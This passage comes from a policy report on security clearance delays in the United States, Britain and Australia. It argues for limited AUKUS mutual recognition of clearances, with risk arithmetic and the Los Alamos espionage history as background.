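| Initiation (reviewing the application and sending it to investigators) | 20 | 21 |
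| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Decision | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

For both Top Secret and Secret clearances, officials take longer to decide on a finished file than investigators take to compile it. According to the minutes of the committee's March meeting (NISPPAC, 2026), this is because DCSA had been working through its backlog of investigations, and the completed files piled up at the decision stage, where 3,000 Top Secret and 9,000 Secret cases were overdue. The agency expected a marked improvement by the following quarter.

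The head of the Pentagon office that reviews proposed refusals told the March meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. An employer can therefore be fairly sure that a new hire will get her clearance, but cannot predict when.

The table leaves out some delays. People who need intelligence material must get a further approval after they are cleared. An Air Force trial cut the time this takes by 60 to 80 percent, and a Pentagon official estimated that it let contractors bill about $100 million more a year.

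Staff who already hold clearances can also face delays. According to ExecutiveGov, a contractors' representative told the September meeting that an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can stop someone from moving to a new post or programme. About 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled in continuous vetting. Firms asked DCSA how long it takes to resolve an alert, and the agency said it would work on better measures.

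### Why older American figures look better

For the last three months of 2025, DCSA reported waits of 227 days for Top Secret clearances and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs. These figures cover every case, while the September figures cover only the fastest 90 percent, a standard Congress set in 2004. The 41-day increase in the Secret figure since September therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the wait grew.

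The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of federal vetting, shows the effect of the change at the investigation stage. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives average times for both all cases and the fastest nine-tenths. The "High Risk" category includes Top Secret cases, and "Moderate Risk" includes Secret ones. The last column below is calculated from the other two. If all cases average 82 days and the fastest nine-tenths average 67, the slowest tenth must average (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217 days, give or take about ten for rounding.

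| Investigations, April to June 2026 | Fastest 90% | All cases | Slowest 10% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Risk | 67 days | 82 days | about 217 days |
| Moderate Risk | 49 days | 57 days | about 129 days |

The old method therefore left out people whose investigations took around three times as long as everyone else's. If including them lengthened the whole wait by the same proportion as the investigation stage, the contractor figures for late 2025 would have been roughly 278 days for Top Secret and 181 for Secret under the new method. By this estimate, the Top Secret wait has fallen since then and the Secret wait has grown by about two weeks. The estimate is rough because the decision stage may have more or fewer slow cases than the investigation stage.

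Official government-wide averages, which also include soldiers and civil servants, are lower than those for contractors' staff. In the last quarter of 2025, the fastest 90 percent of all national security applicants took an average of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret. The fastest 90 percent of contractors' staff took an average of 22 days longer for Top Secret and 64 days longer for Secret. By the following quarter, the government-wide averages had dropped to 148 days for Top Secret and 85 for Secret, against targets of 75 and 40.

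The Council does not explain why contractors wait longer. Secret investigations for contractors averaged 59 days in the September figures, almost the same as the 57 days for all Moderate Risk cases, so most of the gap at that level probably comes from the decision stage. A firm planning its hiring should use the contractor figures.

Even figures for the same quarter can differ. In its report for January to March 2026, the Performance Accountability Council announced that investigations were the fastest in over a decade, taking 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret "by the end of the quarter". In its next report, it gave 90 and 51 days for the same quarter. Both sets of figures cover the fastest 90 percent of investigations, but the first set may describe only the quarter's final weeks.

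### What the auditors found

Many of the older figures are inaccurate or incomplete, which is a worse problem than the missing tenth. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) used to oversee vetting from April to June 2024. They came from seven agencies, which report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances. GAO found 39 percent of the statistics inaccurate and another 24 percent incomplete. For one small agency, the National Capital Planning Commission, ODNI had none of the 39 statistics GAO looked for.

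Of the 42 timing statistics, 36 (86 percent) were inaccurate, and a third of the 42 were wrong by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors arose because DCSA miscalculated the fastest 90 percent. ODNI's guidance was to remove the slowest tenth of cases by total time and then average each stage over the rest. DCSA also removed the slowest tenth at each stage separately.

Suppose ten people apply. Nine finish initiation in 20 days, and the tenth takes 110 days but moves quickly afterwards, so someone else has the longest total time. Under the guidance, officials exclude the person with the longest total and average the other nine, which gives 30 days for initiation. Under DCSA's method, they exclude the 110-day case instead and get 20 days. A similar error made the reported initiation average for the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, 28 days instead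 of 36. It also made the Pentagon appear to have met a goal for contractors that it had missed.

DCSA used this method from fiscal year 2020 and corrected it in October 2024, at the start of fiscal year 2025. The published times for 2020 to 2024 are therefore too short, and a graph from 2023 to 2025 would show a slowdown partly caused by the correction. GAO could not check whether the agencies' underlying case records were accurate, so it may have missed errors.

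GAO also found that ODNI started counting only when applicants submitted their forms. Officials said people typically take 3 to 10 days to complete the form and another 2 to 5 to correct any mistakes, so the figures could omit as many as 15 days. ODNI planned to start including this time in fiscal year 2026. However, the official answer to a question at the March 2026 NISPPAC meeting was that initiation begins after the applicant has sent the form, so the 243 days may still exclude the time spent on it.

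ODNI neither accepted nor rejected GAO's four recommendations, which included a process for testing whether agencies' data are reliable.

### More cases are waiting

DCSA carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations, so its backlog is a useful warning of delays. Pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third fiscal quarter (April to June), according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. Continuous vetting caused part of the increase, as alerts that needed an investigator grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in that quarter. The armed forces and other agencies also sent in more new applicants.

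The Council's main report for the same quarter gives a total of only 121,000. That total may exclude the 27,000 alerts, which would explain most of the difference, but neither document says so.

Investigations continued to speed up that quarter despite the extra work. The Council doubts this will last and warns that the larger backlog could slow them down. Three months earlier, DCSA had expected to have fewer than 100,000 cases by the end of September.

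### Britain and Australia

Britain publishes targets but not current waiting times. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) covers delays in 2022. UK Security Vetting aimed to finish 85 percent of Security Checks within 25 days and 85 percent of Developed Vetting cases within 95. In April 2022, it met the Developed Vetting target time in only 7 percent of cases. The lowest rate for Security Checks, which it counts together with a lower-level check, was 15 percent, in September 2022. By November the figures had risen to 54 and 36 percent, but Developed Vetting renewals were taking an average of 255 days.

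UK Security Vetting completed a recovery programme on 1 April 2024, and ministers say it has met all its targets since then. Applicants can't easily tell from this how long they will wait. In November 2025 an MP asked for the average time at each clearance level, and the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis gave no figures (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). He also said that the service regularly reviews its targets, so the ones it now meets may not be those of 2023. In April 2026 he declined to give the longest wait of the past two years, saying that detailed performance data could prejudice national security (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026).

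Developed Vetting may soon change. On 20 April 2026 the Prime Minister asked Sir Adrian Fulford to lead a rapid review of the whole process, including cases where departments overruled the vetters' advice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026).

Australia is more open about processing times. AGSVA (2026) publishes the median time for cases it completed in the past twelve months, and last updated the figures on 26 November. The medians are in business days, so the last column gives them in calendar days for comparison with the American figures.

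| Clearance | Median (business days) | Target (business days) | Median (calendar days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Vetting 1 (up to SECRET) | 70 | 70 | about 98 |
| Negative Vetting 2 (up to TOP SECRET) | 105 | 100 | about 147 |
| Positive Vetting (the most sensitive material) | 184 | 180 | about 258 |
| Positive Vetting, priority cases | 84 | 90 | about 118 |

These times are counted only from the point when AGSVA has checked that the application form is complete. According to AGSVA, applicants have up to 20 business days to fill in the form, and the agency then aims to check it within 10 business days. If both steps took the full time, an applicant for Negative Vetting 2 would wait about 189 calendar days in total in a typical case.

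That is still well below the American average of 243 days, but the two figures measure different things. A few very slow cases can raise an average a great deal while barely changing a median. Australia's targets also applied only to "routine, non-complex" applications under the service charter in AGSVA (2024), and an applicant who has lived in several countries might well not count as routine.

### What does a border add?

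A joint project can add four kinds of delay to the domestic wait.

The first comes during vetting, if the applicant has lived abroad. British vetters who ask Spain to search its records have to wait for a reply. Applicants who have lived abroad are probably more common among the slowest tenth of American investigations, which average about 217 days at the higher level, than among the rest. But the Council does not report how many of the slow cases involve foreign residence, and an investigation can also take longer because of debts, arrests or a former employer who doesn't answer.

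The security assurance comes next. Neither the Council's progress reports nor AGSVA's performance table shows how long it takes. The reply is short, so any long delay would probably come from the request waiting in a queue at one of the two security authorities.

The wait for visits is easier to estimate from the host countries' notice periods, which are 20 working days in Britain and 21 in the United States. These are minimums, and approvals may take longer. For an American who needs a new Top Secret clearance and then must visit a British yard, the notice adds 28 calendar days to the 243 for the clearance, or about 10 percent of the total wait. For a Secret clearance, the share is about 12 percent. The true share is higher if foreign checks or the assurance also cause delays.

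Crossing a border adds the most time when someone moves to a foreign employer and has to be vetted again. If an American shipbuilder hired the British sonar engineer, she would need a Limited Access Authorization. DCSA's September figures do not show these cases separately, but they have the same standard of investigation as Top Secret cases. If hers took as long as the average Top Secret case, she would wait eight months to see SECRET drawings.

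An American who moves between two parts of the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, has a much easier time. The Council calls this a "transfer of trust", and DCSA takes about two days to approve one. The table compares the engineers' options:

| Move | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared American changes post within the Department of War | About 2 days | Measured |
| Cleared Briton goes to an American yard as a visitor | At least 21 working days | Notice period |
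| Cleared Briton takes a job with an American contractor | About 243 days | Estimate from Top Secret cases |
| American joins a US intelligence agency, with or without a clearance | 9 to 12 months | Agencies' own average |

The last row comes from the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a guide for job applicants, which warns that an existing clearance may not shorten the process. An American could therefore wait longer to move between agencies in Washington than a British engineer would to join an American shipbuilder. The two-day transfer fairly reflects how quickly one department can act when it holds the records and trusts its own earlier decision. The Council does not yet have reliable data on transfers across the rest of the government.

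Crossing a border accounts for only a small part of the wait if each government vets its own people and they work abroad as visitors. But if an engineer who has already been vetted changes employer and the host country starts the vetting again, nearly all of the wait is due to the border.

### How many people would a project have waiting?

Suppose an American contractor on a joint project hires 120 people a year at a steady rate, and each needs a Top Secret clearance. The number waiting at any time is the number hired per day multiplied by the average wait in days:

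120 ÷ 365 × 243 ≈ 80 people

The firm would be paying 80 people who could not yet do the classified work it hired them for. If they needed only Secret clearances, the number would be 65. The firm could avoid paying them by making each job offer conditional on the clearance, but some candidates would take other work while they waited.

The start of the project would be even harder. If the first recruits applied on 4 January 2027 and their clearances took the average time, they would get them around 4 September, and about ten more people would get theirs each month after that.

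Interim access can shorten the wait considerably. Agencies can make a preliminary determination based on a person's form, fingerprints and a few quick checks, which lets the person start work while the full investigation continues. From April to June 2026, these determinations took an average of 24 days for High Risk posts and 11 days for Moderate Risk posts. The Council estimates that about 80 percent of people being vetted can start work this way.

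That percentage is probably too high for a classified project. Only about half of agencies supplied data for the previous quarter, and they measured in different ways. The figures also include many jobs that involve no secrets, such as low-risk posts at the Department of Agriculture. Even after starting work, the engineer would need an interim clearance to see classified information. A foreign partner could also decline to release its drawings to someone whose vetting was unfinished.

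The table therefore tries more than one share. It assumes that those who get interim access wait 24 days and everyone else waits 243.

| Share of the 120 hires with interim access | People waiting at any time |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Half | 44 |
| 80 percent | 22 |

If 80 percent of people received interim access, about 22 would be waiting at any one time (120 × (0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 243) ÷ 365). Halving the time for a full clearance would help the project less, because 40 people would still be waiting. The 22 would mostly be people whose forms had raised a question, and they might well wait longer than the average.

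A joint project would add to these numbers in two ways. If every recruit also had to give 28 days' notice before a first visit to a British yard, about nine more people would be waiting at any time. Non-citizens on Limited Access Authorizations also cannot have interim access. If 12 of the 120 recruits were foreign engineers on these authorizations, and 80 percent of the Americans got interim access, the queue for clearances would grow from 22 people to 28. Eight of the 28 would be foreign engineers, although they made up only a tenth of the hires.

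## Should the AUKUS partners accept one another's clearances?

AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Under Pillar 1, Australia will acquire up to eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4*, part of a committee's review of the defence department's annual report. Some will be American Virginia-class boats, and the rest will be SSN-AUKUS, a new class that Britain and Australia will each build. Pillar 2 covers other advanced military technology, including artificial intelligence, quantum technology and hypersonic missiles. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the British Prime Minister's special representative on AUKUS, said in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that he expected the first British SSN-AUKUS in the late 2030s and the first Australian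 one in the early 2040s.

The three countries already share intelligence as members of the Five Eyes, so they should find it easier than most to trust one another's vetting. But an engineer with a British clearance still cannot take a classified job in Connecticut or Adelaide on that clearance alone.

### Why easier exports did not settle who may see secrets

The partners dealt with export controls first. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) normally require American firms to get a licence before sending defence technology abroad. The United States created an exemption for approved firms in the AUKUS countries, and Britain introduced a matching open licence on 16 August 2024, as UK Defence Journal reported.

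Firms must join an "authorised user community" to benefit. Samira Braund of ADS Group, a British trade association, told the House of Commons Defence Committee on 21 October 2025 that about 250 British organisations had joined, compared with about 600 in Australia. Some British applications had taken four to six months, though she thought the wait had fallen to about one month.

The exemption also leaves out technologies on an American exclusion list, and researchers and firms have asked for more items to qualify, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025). Nuclear propulsion is on the list, but Steve Carlier, president of Rolls-Royce Submarines, said this makes little difference to Pillar 1 because the governments exchange reactor technology under a separate treaty. He wants firms in all three countries to be able to exchange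 it directly, as British and American firms already can under a 1958 agreement.

An export exemption allows technology to cross a border without a licence, but it does not give anyone a security clearance. If a shipyard in Barrow and a supplier in Adelaide both belong to the authorised user community, the shipyard may not need a licence to send the supplier a SECRET drawing of a valve. It still needs a decision to release the drawing, a cleared recipient with a need to know, and an approved system at each end.

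Sophia Gaston, a researcher at King's College London who has led an industry forum on AUKUS, told the House of Commons Defence Committee on 9 September 2025 that the ITAR reforms were a milestone, but that their use had been "profoundly inhibited by the absence of the fundamental building blocks of co-operation". She was referring in particular to the lack of mutual recognition of clearances and classifications. She said companies run into these barriers every day, even between their own offices in the three countries.

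### How serious is the problem now?

The firms building the submarines gave the committee a milder account. Harry Holt, who runs the nuclear business of the engineering company Babcock, said each country has its own way of classifying documents and clearing people. He thought this was "probably an irritant" for now and would become more of a challenge over time. He wanted the governments to agree on equivalents, so that firms would know how to treat what they received.

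Carlier did not think the arrangements for moving people were a particular problem at the present scale, but he expected them to become one as numbers grew. He expected three classification regimes to continue, with statements of equivalence and an agreed way of handling documents. Rolls-Royce has worked this way with the Americans for many years.

Calvin Bailey, a Labour member of the committee who had worked in a Five Eyes organisation, thought this too modest. In his experience, people from different countries could use the same language for secret information, and he wanted AUKUS to aim for that. He also pointed out that Rolls-Royce has unusually long experience working with the United States, which newer suppliers lack.

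That difference probably explains much of the disagreement between Gaston and Carlier. Rolls-Royce has had decades to work out procedures with one partner, in one field, under one treaty, while a software firm that joins a Pillar 2 project has none of these advantages. Matthew Evans of techUK, whose members mostly work on Pillar 2, also asked for more work on the equivalence of clearances.

Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026), a summary of the committee's findings, quotes a complaint from Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy, that experts can lose their clearances while supporting an AUKUS partner. They then have to reapply when they come home, which costs the firm money and keeps them from useful work.

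A British clearance can lapse while its holder is abroad because Britain ties it to a sponsor and a current need for access. American acceptance of British clearances would not solve this problem, but Britain could change the rule on its own.

Some of the other complaints had little to do with foreign governments. Michelle Scrogham, the MP for Barrow, said constituents had lost jobs because their clearances did not come through in time. Andrew Kinniburgh of the trade body Make UK Defence said companies could no longer sponsor clearances for other organisations, so small firms had to rely on the Ministry of Defence, which he called "a massive bottleneck". The ministry said in a written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that firms can usually start bidding without a clearance and that its project team begins the vetting if they need access. That does not fully answer Kinniburgh's complaint,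 because he also worried that small firms miss the classified conversations that come before a contract.

The table separates these complaints by what would solve them.

| Complaint | Who raised it | Would mutual recognition solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each country classifies and handles documents differently | Gaston, Holt | No. The governments need a table of equivalents and common handling rules |
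| Each country clears people under its own regime | Gaston, Holt, Evans | Yes |
| Experts lose their clearance while abroad | Mott MacDonald | Only if the home country also keeps the clearance active |
| Small firms depend on the ministry to sponsor them | Kinniburgh | No |
| New recruits wait too long for a first clearance | Scrogham | No |

The witnesses from Babcock, Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems did not say how many people or days they had lost because the countries' clearance regimes differ, and they have an interest in easier rules. Their evidence is good reason to believe that the problem exists and will grow, but it does not reliably show how large the problem is.

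### What the committee recommended and how ministers responded

In its *8th Report*, published on 28 April 2026, the House of Commons Defence Committee asked the government to set out within six months a clear plan for "mutual recognition or continuity" of clearances for AUKUS work, according to Beyond the Vote. Continuity would cover Mott MacDonald's experts, and a government could provide it without adopting mutual recognition.

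An MP then asked what progress ministers had made on recognition of clearances. Dan Jarvis reported none in his answer of 8 June, but said Britain was committed to "full steam ahead" on AUKUS and would respond to the committee in due course (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The government's formal reply appeared on 9 July, 11 days after the deadline, as the House of Commons Defence Committee's *1st Special Report* (2026). If ministers accepted the committee's timetable, the plan was due by 28 October.

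A plan would have to involve several departments. The Cabinet Office deals with other governments on clearances, the Ministry of Defence runs the submarine programme, and the Home Office controls visas. In a press release reposted in Wired-Gov's *AUKUS*, the committee said it was not confident that such coordination would happen without visible leadership from the Prime Minister.

Britain also cannot introduce mutual recognition alone. Gaston said all three countries would have to act, but that the United States had always been the most conservative about security. In October 2025 she told a House of Lords committee that Washington would ultimately make many of the decisions, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

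The countries' existing rules support her view. Australia already converts some Five Eyes clearances, while the United States offers foreigners only a Limited Access Authorization, which requires a new investigation.

The American and Australian governments have each reviewed AUKUS but have not published their reviews, and Britain has not published Lovegrove's. According to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026), Jarvis told MPs on 21 May 2026 that Britain was withholding it to protect what American, Australian and other contributors had said in confidence. Greene reports in *Albanese confident AUKUS will go ahead despite report UK contributions ‘faltering’* that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, again declared full confidence in the partnership after the committee's report. His statement does not commit Australia to changing its clearance rules.

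### The AUKUS visa

Witnesses often discussed clearances together with an "AUKUS visa", which would make it easier for staff to move between the three countries, but the two solve separate problems. A welder from Barrow would need a visa to live and work in Adelaide and a separate clearance to enter a classified workshop there.

Holt thought a visa could speed up secondments, and Lovegrove called himself "a big fan" of the idea. Bailey suggested the visa could also help governments keep track of people with rare skills and attract young people who wanted a trade they could practise abroad.

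Ministers have been less keen. In *AUKUS Letter to Baroness Stuart*, Minto (2024) wrote for the previous government that existing visas were flexible enough and that the government was not looking to create a new one. Luke Pollard, a defence minister in the present government, took much the same view, telling the House of Commons Defence Committee on 2 December 2025 that the current system worked for the numbers involved and that the government would keep the matter under review.

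Pollard also worried about a "brain drain" from Britain to Australia. Vice Admiral Sir Chris Gardner, who heads Britain's Submarine Delivery Agency, said the Australians shared this concern because their own submarines depend on the British programme staying ahead of theirs. Lovegrove had seen little evidence of this so far. He thought family ties and good careers at home kept most people where they were.

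The committee's chair argued that families were the real difficulty with visas, since few people will move for several years without them. In its report, the committee also listed spouses' jobs and tax as barriers and recommended that the government consider an AUKUS visa. When an MP later asked about the idea, Jarvis again deferred to the government's forthcoming response, according to Parallel Parliament.

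The same concern about losing staff applies to clearances. If American shipyards could hire any cleared British engineer within days, British yards might have to pay more to keep them. But vetting is an expensive way to discourage people from leaving, and it also stops the short postings that Britain wants.

### The case for recognition

The United States already relies on British vetting when a cleared British engineer visits. If an American shipyard hires the same engineer, American investigators vet her again from the start, which may take eight months, even though her history and loyalties have not changed. It is hard to see why British vetting that is good enough for a visit should count for so little when she is hired.

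Employees normally have more contact with a site than visitors do. They stay longer, make friends there and may overhear things that nobody meant to release to them. That justifies some extra checks but does not obviously justify repeating the whole investigation.

If American investigators vet a British engineer whom Britain has already cleared, they may find very little new. If she has spent her life in Britain, most of the relevant police records, bank accounts and former colleagues are there, so the Americans have to ask for British help or work without it. They are most likely to add something if American intelligence agencies know of a contact that British vetters missed, and they could search for that without interviewing people who know her.

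If American shipyards hired 100 engineers whom Britain had already cleared, and each waited 243 days, the estimated time for a Limited Access Authorization, their combined wait would be 24,300 days, or about 67 years. In the United States, 98 percent of contractors' applications and reinvestigations end favourably. At that rate, the second vetting would reject two of the 100 engineers, which is about 33 years of waiting for each rejection.

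The true rate of refusal might be lower still, because Britain would already have turned away the most doubtful applicants. The engineers could keep working in Britain while they waited, so the partnership would not lose all of that time. If one of the two people refused were a spy, keeping that person out might justify the 33 years of waiting.

Recognition would also help the partners use scarce staff. Holt thought that, in some areas, the countries could cover one another's busy periods if staff could move more easily among the three programmes, though he did not expect them to move freely. For example, if a shipyard needs 20 extra reactor specialists for the next six months, a clearance process that takes eight months is too slow to help.

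### The case against

A partner that accepted all British clearances would have to accept people it would never clear itself. For example, if a British official decided that the Brazilian researcher's citizenship did not matter and gave him a Security Check, full recognition would exempt him from the American citizenship rule.

The countries also monitor people differently after clearing them. An American security officer used to continuous vetting could reasonably regard a nine-year-old British clearance as weaker evidence than a new one, but the two would count equally under simple recognition.

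If a British department clears someone against its vetters' advice, it accepts the risk on Britain's behalf. With full recognition, it would also accept that risk for an American shipyard, and the Americans might never learn of the disagreement, because a security assurance does not include the vetters' doubts.

The host could still keep a doubtful person off its site, but it could not withdraw the clearance. If it refused entry, it would have to explain to an ally why it did not trust someone the ally had approved. Officials may let a doubtful person in to avoid that conversation.

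Security matters even more for submarines. Lovegrove told the committee that an enemy who learned a submarine's acoustic signature, the pattern of sound that identifies it, could find and destroy it much more easily. He did not want any country to become less rigorous in protecting such information. A navy cannot easily change a submarine's signature after it leaks. Since Britain and Australia will build to a common design, a leak from one could endanger the crews of both.

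Lovegrove also said Australia would have to improve its security quickly, because it has fewer large defence companies and less experience of this kind of work. He meant its security environment in general, and did not say that Australia vets people badly. But a partner has to trust the site and the computer system as well as the person.

### What would the weakest vetting cost?

Opponents of recognition often compare it to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The arithmetic below uses hypothetical figures to show where that comparison works and where it misleads. Countries A, B and C do not stand for the AUKUS partners.

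Suppose each country has 1,000 cleared people on a joint project, and one applicant in 500 who reaches the vetters is a real security risk. Each country's vetters fail to spot a certain share of those risks. The expected number of undetected risks is the number of people, multiplied by the share who are risks, multiplied by the share the vetters miss. The project's total is the sum over the three countries. (For simplicity, the handful of people whom the vetters catch do not change the headcount.)

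| Country | People | Real risks | Share missed | Expected undetected risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| B | 1,000 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| C | 1,000 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Total | 3,000 | 6 | | 1.6 |

If every country vetted as well as A, the total would be 0.6. Country C provides a third of the staff but more than 60 percent of the undetected risks, so A has good reason to worry about C's vetting.

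A country with poor vetting adds little risk if it sends few people. If C sent only 50 people, its share would fall from 1.0 to 0.05, which is less than A's.

A could avoid only part of this risk by refusing to recognize C's clearances. Most of C's people will work in C, where they will see the project's secrets after being vetted only by C. A accepted that when it decided to share. A can vet again only the people who come to work at its own sites.

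Suppose that is 100 people from B and 100 from C. B's 100 would include an expected 0.04 undetected risks (100 ÷ 500 × 0.2), and C's would include 0.1 (100 ÷ 500 × 0.5). Even if A's vetters caught all of them, the project's expected total would fall only from 1.6 to 1.46, about 9 percent.

The real gain would be smaller. If A's vetters missed 10 percent of these risks, independently of B's and C's mistakes, they would remove 0.126. If they relied on the same foreign records as B's and C's vetters and missed the same people, they would remove nothing.

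A could do better by helping C improve its vetting. If C cut its miss rate from 50 to 40 percent, the total would fall by 0.2, more than A could achieve by vetting all 200 arrivals perfectly. The weakest-link danger is real, but most of it comes from sharing secrets with C at all. Common standards and inspections would reduce it more than vetting a few people twice.

One good reply is that people at A's sites may come across secrets A never released to the project, so an undetected risk there could do more damage than one in C. A would then be right to worry about the 0.14 more than its size alone would justify.

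Spies also adapt. If all three countries accepted C's clearance, a hostile intelligence service would have more reason to put its recruits through C's vetting. If that doubled the number of real risks among C's applicants from two to four, C's contribution would rise to 2.0 and the project's total to 2.6. This would cancel any benefit from modest improvements in C's vetting. This effect is probably the best reason for the United States to be cautious, though nobody outside the governments can say how large it would be.

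### Recognition for one programme

The AUKUS partners could accept one another's clearances for a specific list of jobs, a middle course between accepting every clearance and repeating every investigation. Britain and the United States already have a similar arrangement in NATO, where they accept each other's vetting for one purpose and keep control of their national secrets. An AUKUS version would include Australia.

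The governments could limit the risk with terms such as these:

- Recognition covers only listed posts on one programme, and goes no higher than SECRET.
- It covers only citizens of the three countries, so that nobody can use one partner's residence rules to avoid another's citizenship rule.
- Each country meets an agreed minimum standard of vetting and lets the others inspect how it does so.
- The host searches its own security records for each person within a fixed time, perhaps 20 working days, and may refuse access.
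- The host reports any later concern to the country that granted the clearance, which must tell the host at once if it withdraws it.

These terms would deal with most of the objections. The records search would catch cases where the host knows something the home country does not, without another eight months of interviews. A limit of 20 working days would match the notice Britain already requires for a visit. The host would still not learn that a department had overruled its vetters, unless the governments also agreed to disclose such cases.

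The United States would have to give up the most. Recognition would achieve little unless, for the listed posts, Washington relaxed two of its rules on Limited Access Authorizations. One gives priority to available American citizens, and the other bars holders from seeing information from third governments.

Pillar 2 now has a project on which the partners could try accepting one another's clearances. On 30 May 2026 their defence ministers announced a joint programme for uncrewed underwater vehicles, to which Britain will contribute £150 million, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project*. The sensors and weapons are supposed to work on all three countries' vehicles. An Australian team designing a sensor will therefore need to know a good deal about the British and American vehicles. The project involves no nuclear propulsion secrets, so a mistake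 would probably do less harm than one on the submarines.

Accepting one another's clearances would also suit the smaller and newer firms that have the most trouble with the present rules. It could help Pillar 2 produce results, too. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) credits Pillar 2 with setting up important mechanisms for cooperation, but warns that people will judge it by whether it delivers.

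If clearances were recognised for only one programme, an engineer who moved from the underwater vehicles to the submarines would lose the benefit and might have to go through full vetting again. If the partners wrote different terms for every project, firms would also have to learn new rules each time. Britain should in any case keep its experts' clearances active while they work for a partner, since this doesn't require anyone else to recognise them and directly addresses Mott MacDonald's complaint.

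A trial in which 200 people moved between countries would be too small to show whether recognition lets in spies. At the miss rates above, the expected number of spies admitted would be 0.14, so there would most likely be none, whether or not the policy was wise. The host's records searches would be more informative. If American officials searched their files on several hundred cleared Britons and Australians and found no reason to refuse any, they would have little ground for insisting on full investigations. They would have a strong argument for keeping full investigations if they turned away even five or six people.

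## What do earlier joint projects with secret technology show?

When British scientists joined the project to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, the United States accepted their British clearances without repeating the vetting. One of them was a Soviet spy. Three later projects handled shared secrets differently: Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company set up by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands; Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system; and the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a fighter aircraft that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing.

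### The British mission at Los Alamos

Britain could have joined the Americans earlier. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, British scientists thought they were ahead in 1941, and Britain's leaders were unenthusiastic when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. By August 1942, when the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, proposed closer cooperation, the US Army had taken over the American nuclear work. The Americans put the question off, and *Los Alamos Science* (1983) suggests that they probably no longer expected much from Britain.

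Roosevelt and Churchill settled it a year later in Quebec. The UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) records that their agreement took effect on the day they signed it, 19 August 1943. Britain did not publish it as a command paper until 1954. According to the British Academy, the first members of a British team of 19 reached the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in December 1943. The four months from signature to arrival were shorter than the time any of the four recent security agreements took just to enter into force, but the two wartime leaders were acting in secret and did not have to wait for a legislature.

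The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) set rules for releasing information about the atomic bomb project shared by the United States and Britain. Neither country could tell a third party anything about the project without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the work, and its members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information about it. Scientists could exchange information fully with people in the other country who worked on the same part of the research, but the committee had to approve separate arrangements in each field for sharing information about the design and running of large plants.

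The agreement contains nothing about vetting. The officials running the project worked out the procedure themselves, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme. Britain gave the Manhattan District, the army organisation in charge, written assurances that Klaus Fuchs, Bruno Pontecorvo and Allan Nunn May were loyal and trustworthy. American officers did not ask what evidence Britain had or how it had vetted the three men, because Britain was a sovereign nation.

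Fuchs and May passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Pontecorvo fled there in 1950, and investigators never established whether he had spied before that.

Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen, did the most damage. He first worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, which the United States later relied on to enrich uranium, and then moved to Los Alamos. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wrote that the British mission had access to all the laboratory's information and reports, even in areas where the mission did no work. Need-to-know rules therefore did little to limit what Fuchs could take. Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, each estimated that Fuchs had advanced the Soviet programme by about a year.

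### Would a second investigation have stopped him?

An American investigation in 1943 would probably have found very little, because Fuchs had spent most of his life in Germany, where American investigators could not go. The useful information was in Britain, whose government had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named him as a Communist, although it could not check them. According to *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), Britain cleared him despite MI5's concerns, and Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited him, vouched for him.

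The Americans might have become suspicious of Fuchs if they had asked to see the British file on him, but even then he might not have been caught. MI5 watched him for several months in 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

Pontecorvo was an Italian who worked for the Anglo-Canadian team and did not become British until 1948, so Britain was vouching for a third country's national. He had also lived in the United States in 1941 and 1942. The Joint Committee's study suggests that the FBI might have come across Communist activity from those years if it had been responsible for vetting the project's staff. A search of the host's own records, like the one proposed above for AUKUS posts, could have helped with Pontecorvo but hardly with Fuchs.

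The study names four people who betrayed atomic secrets, three of whom had joined the work on British assurances. That count alone is a poor way to compare British and American vetting. About 200,000 people took part in the three countries' wartime work, but only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union a broad picture, and British scientists were heavily represented among them. Soviet officers sought out people with that knowledge. The fourth person named, David Greenglass, was an American soldier whom the army sent to Los Alamos even though he had joined the Young Communist League at 16.

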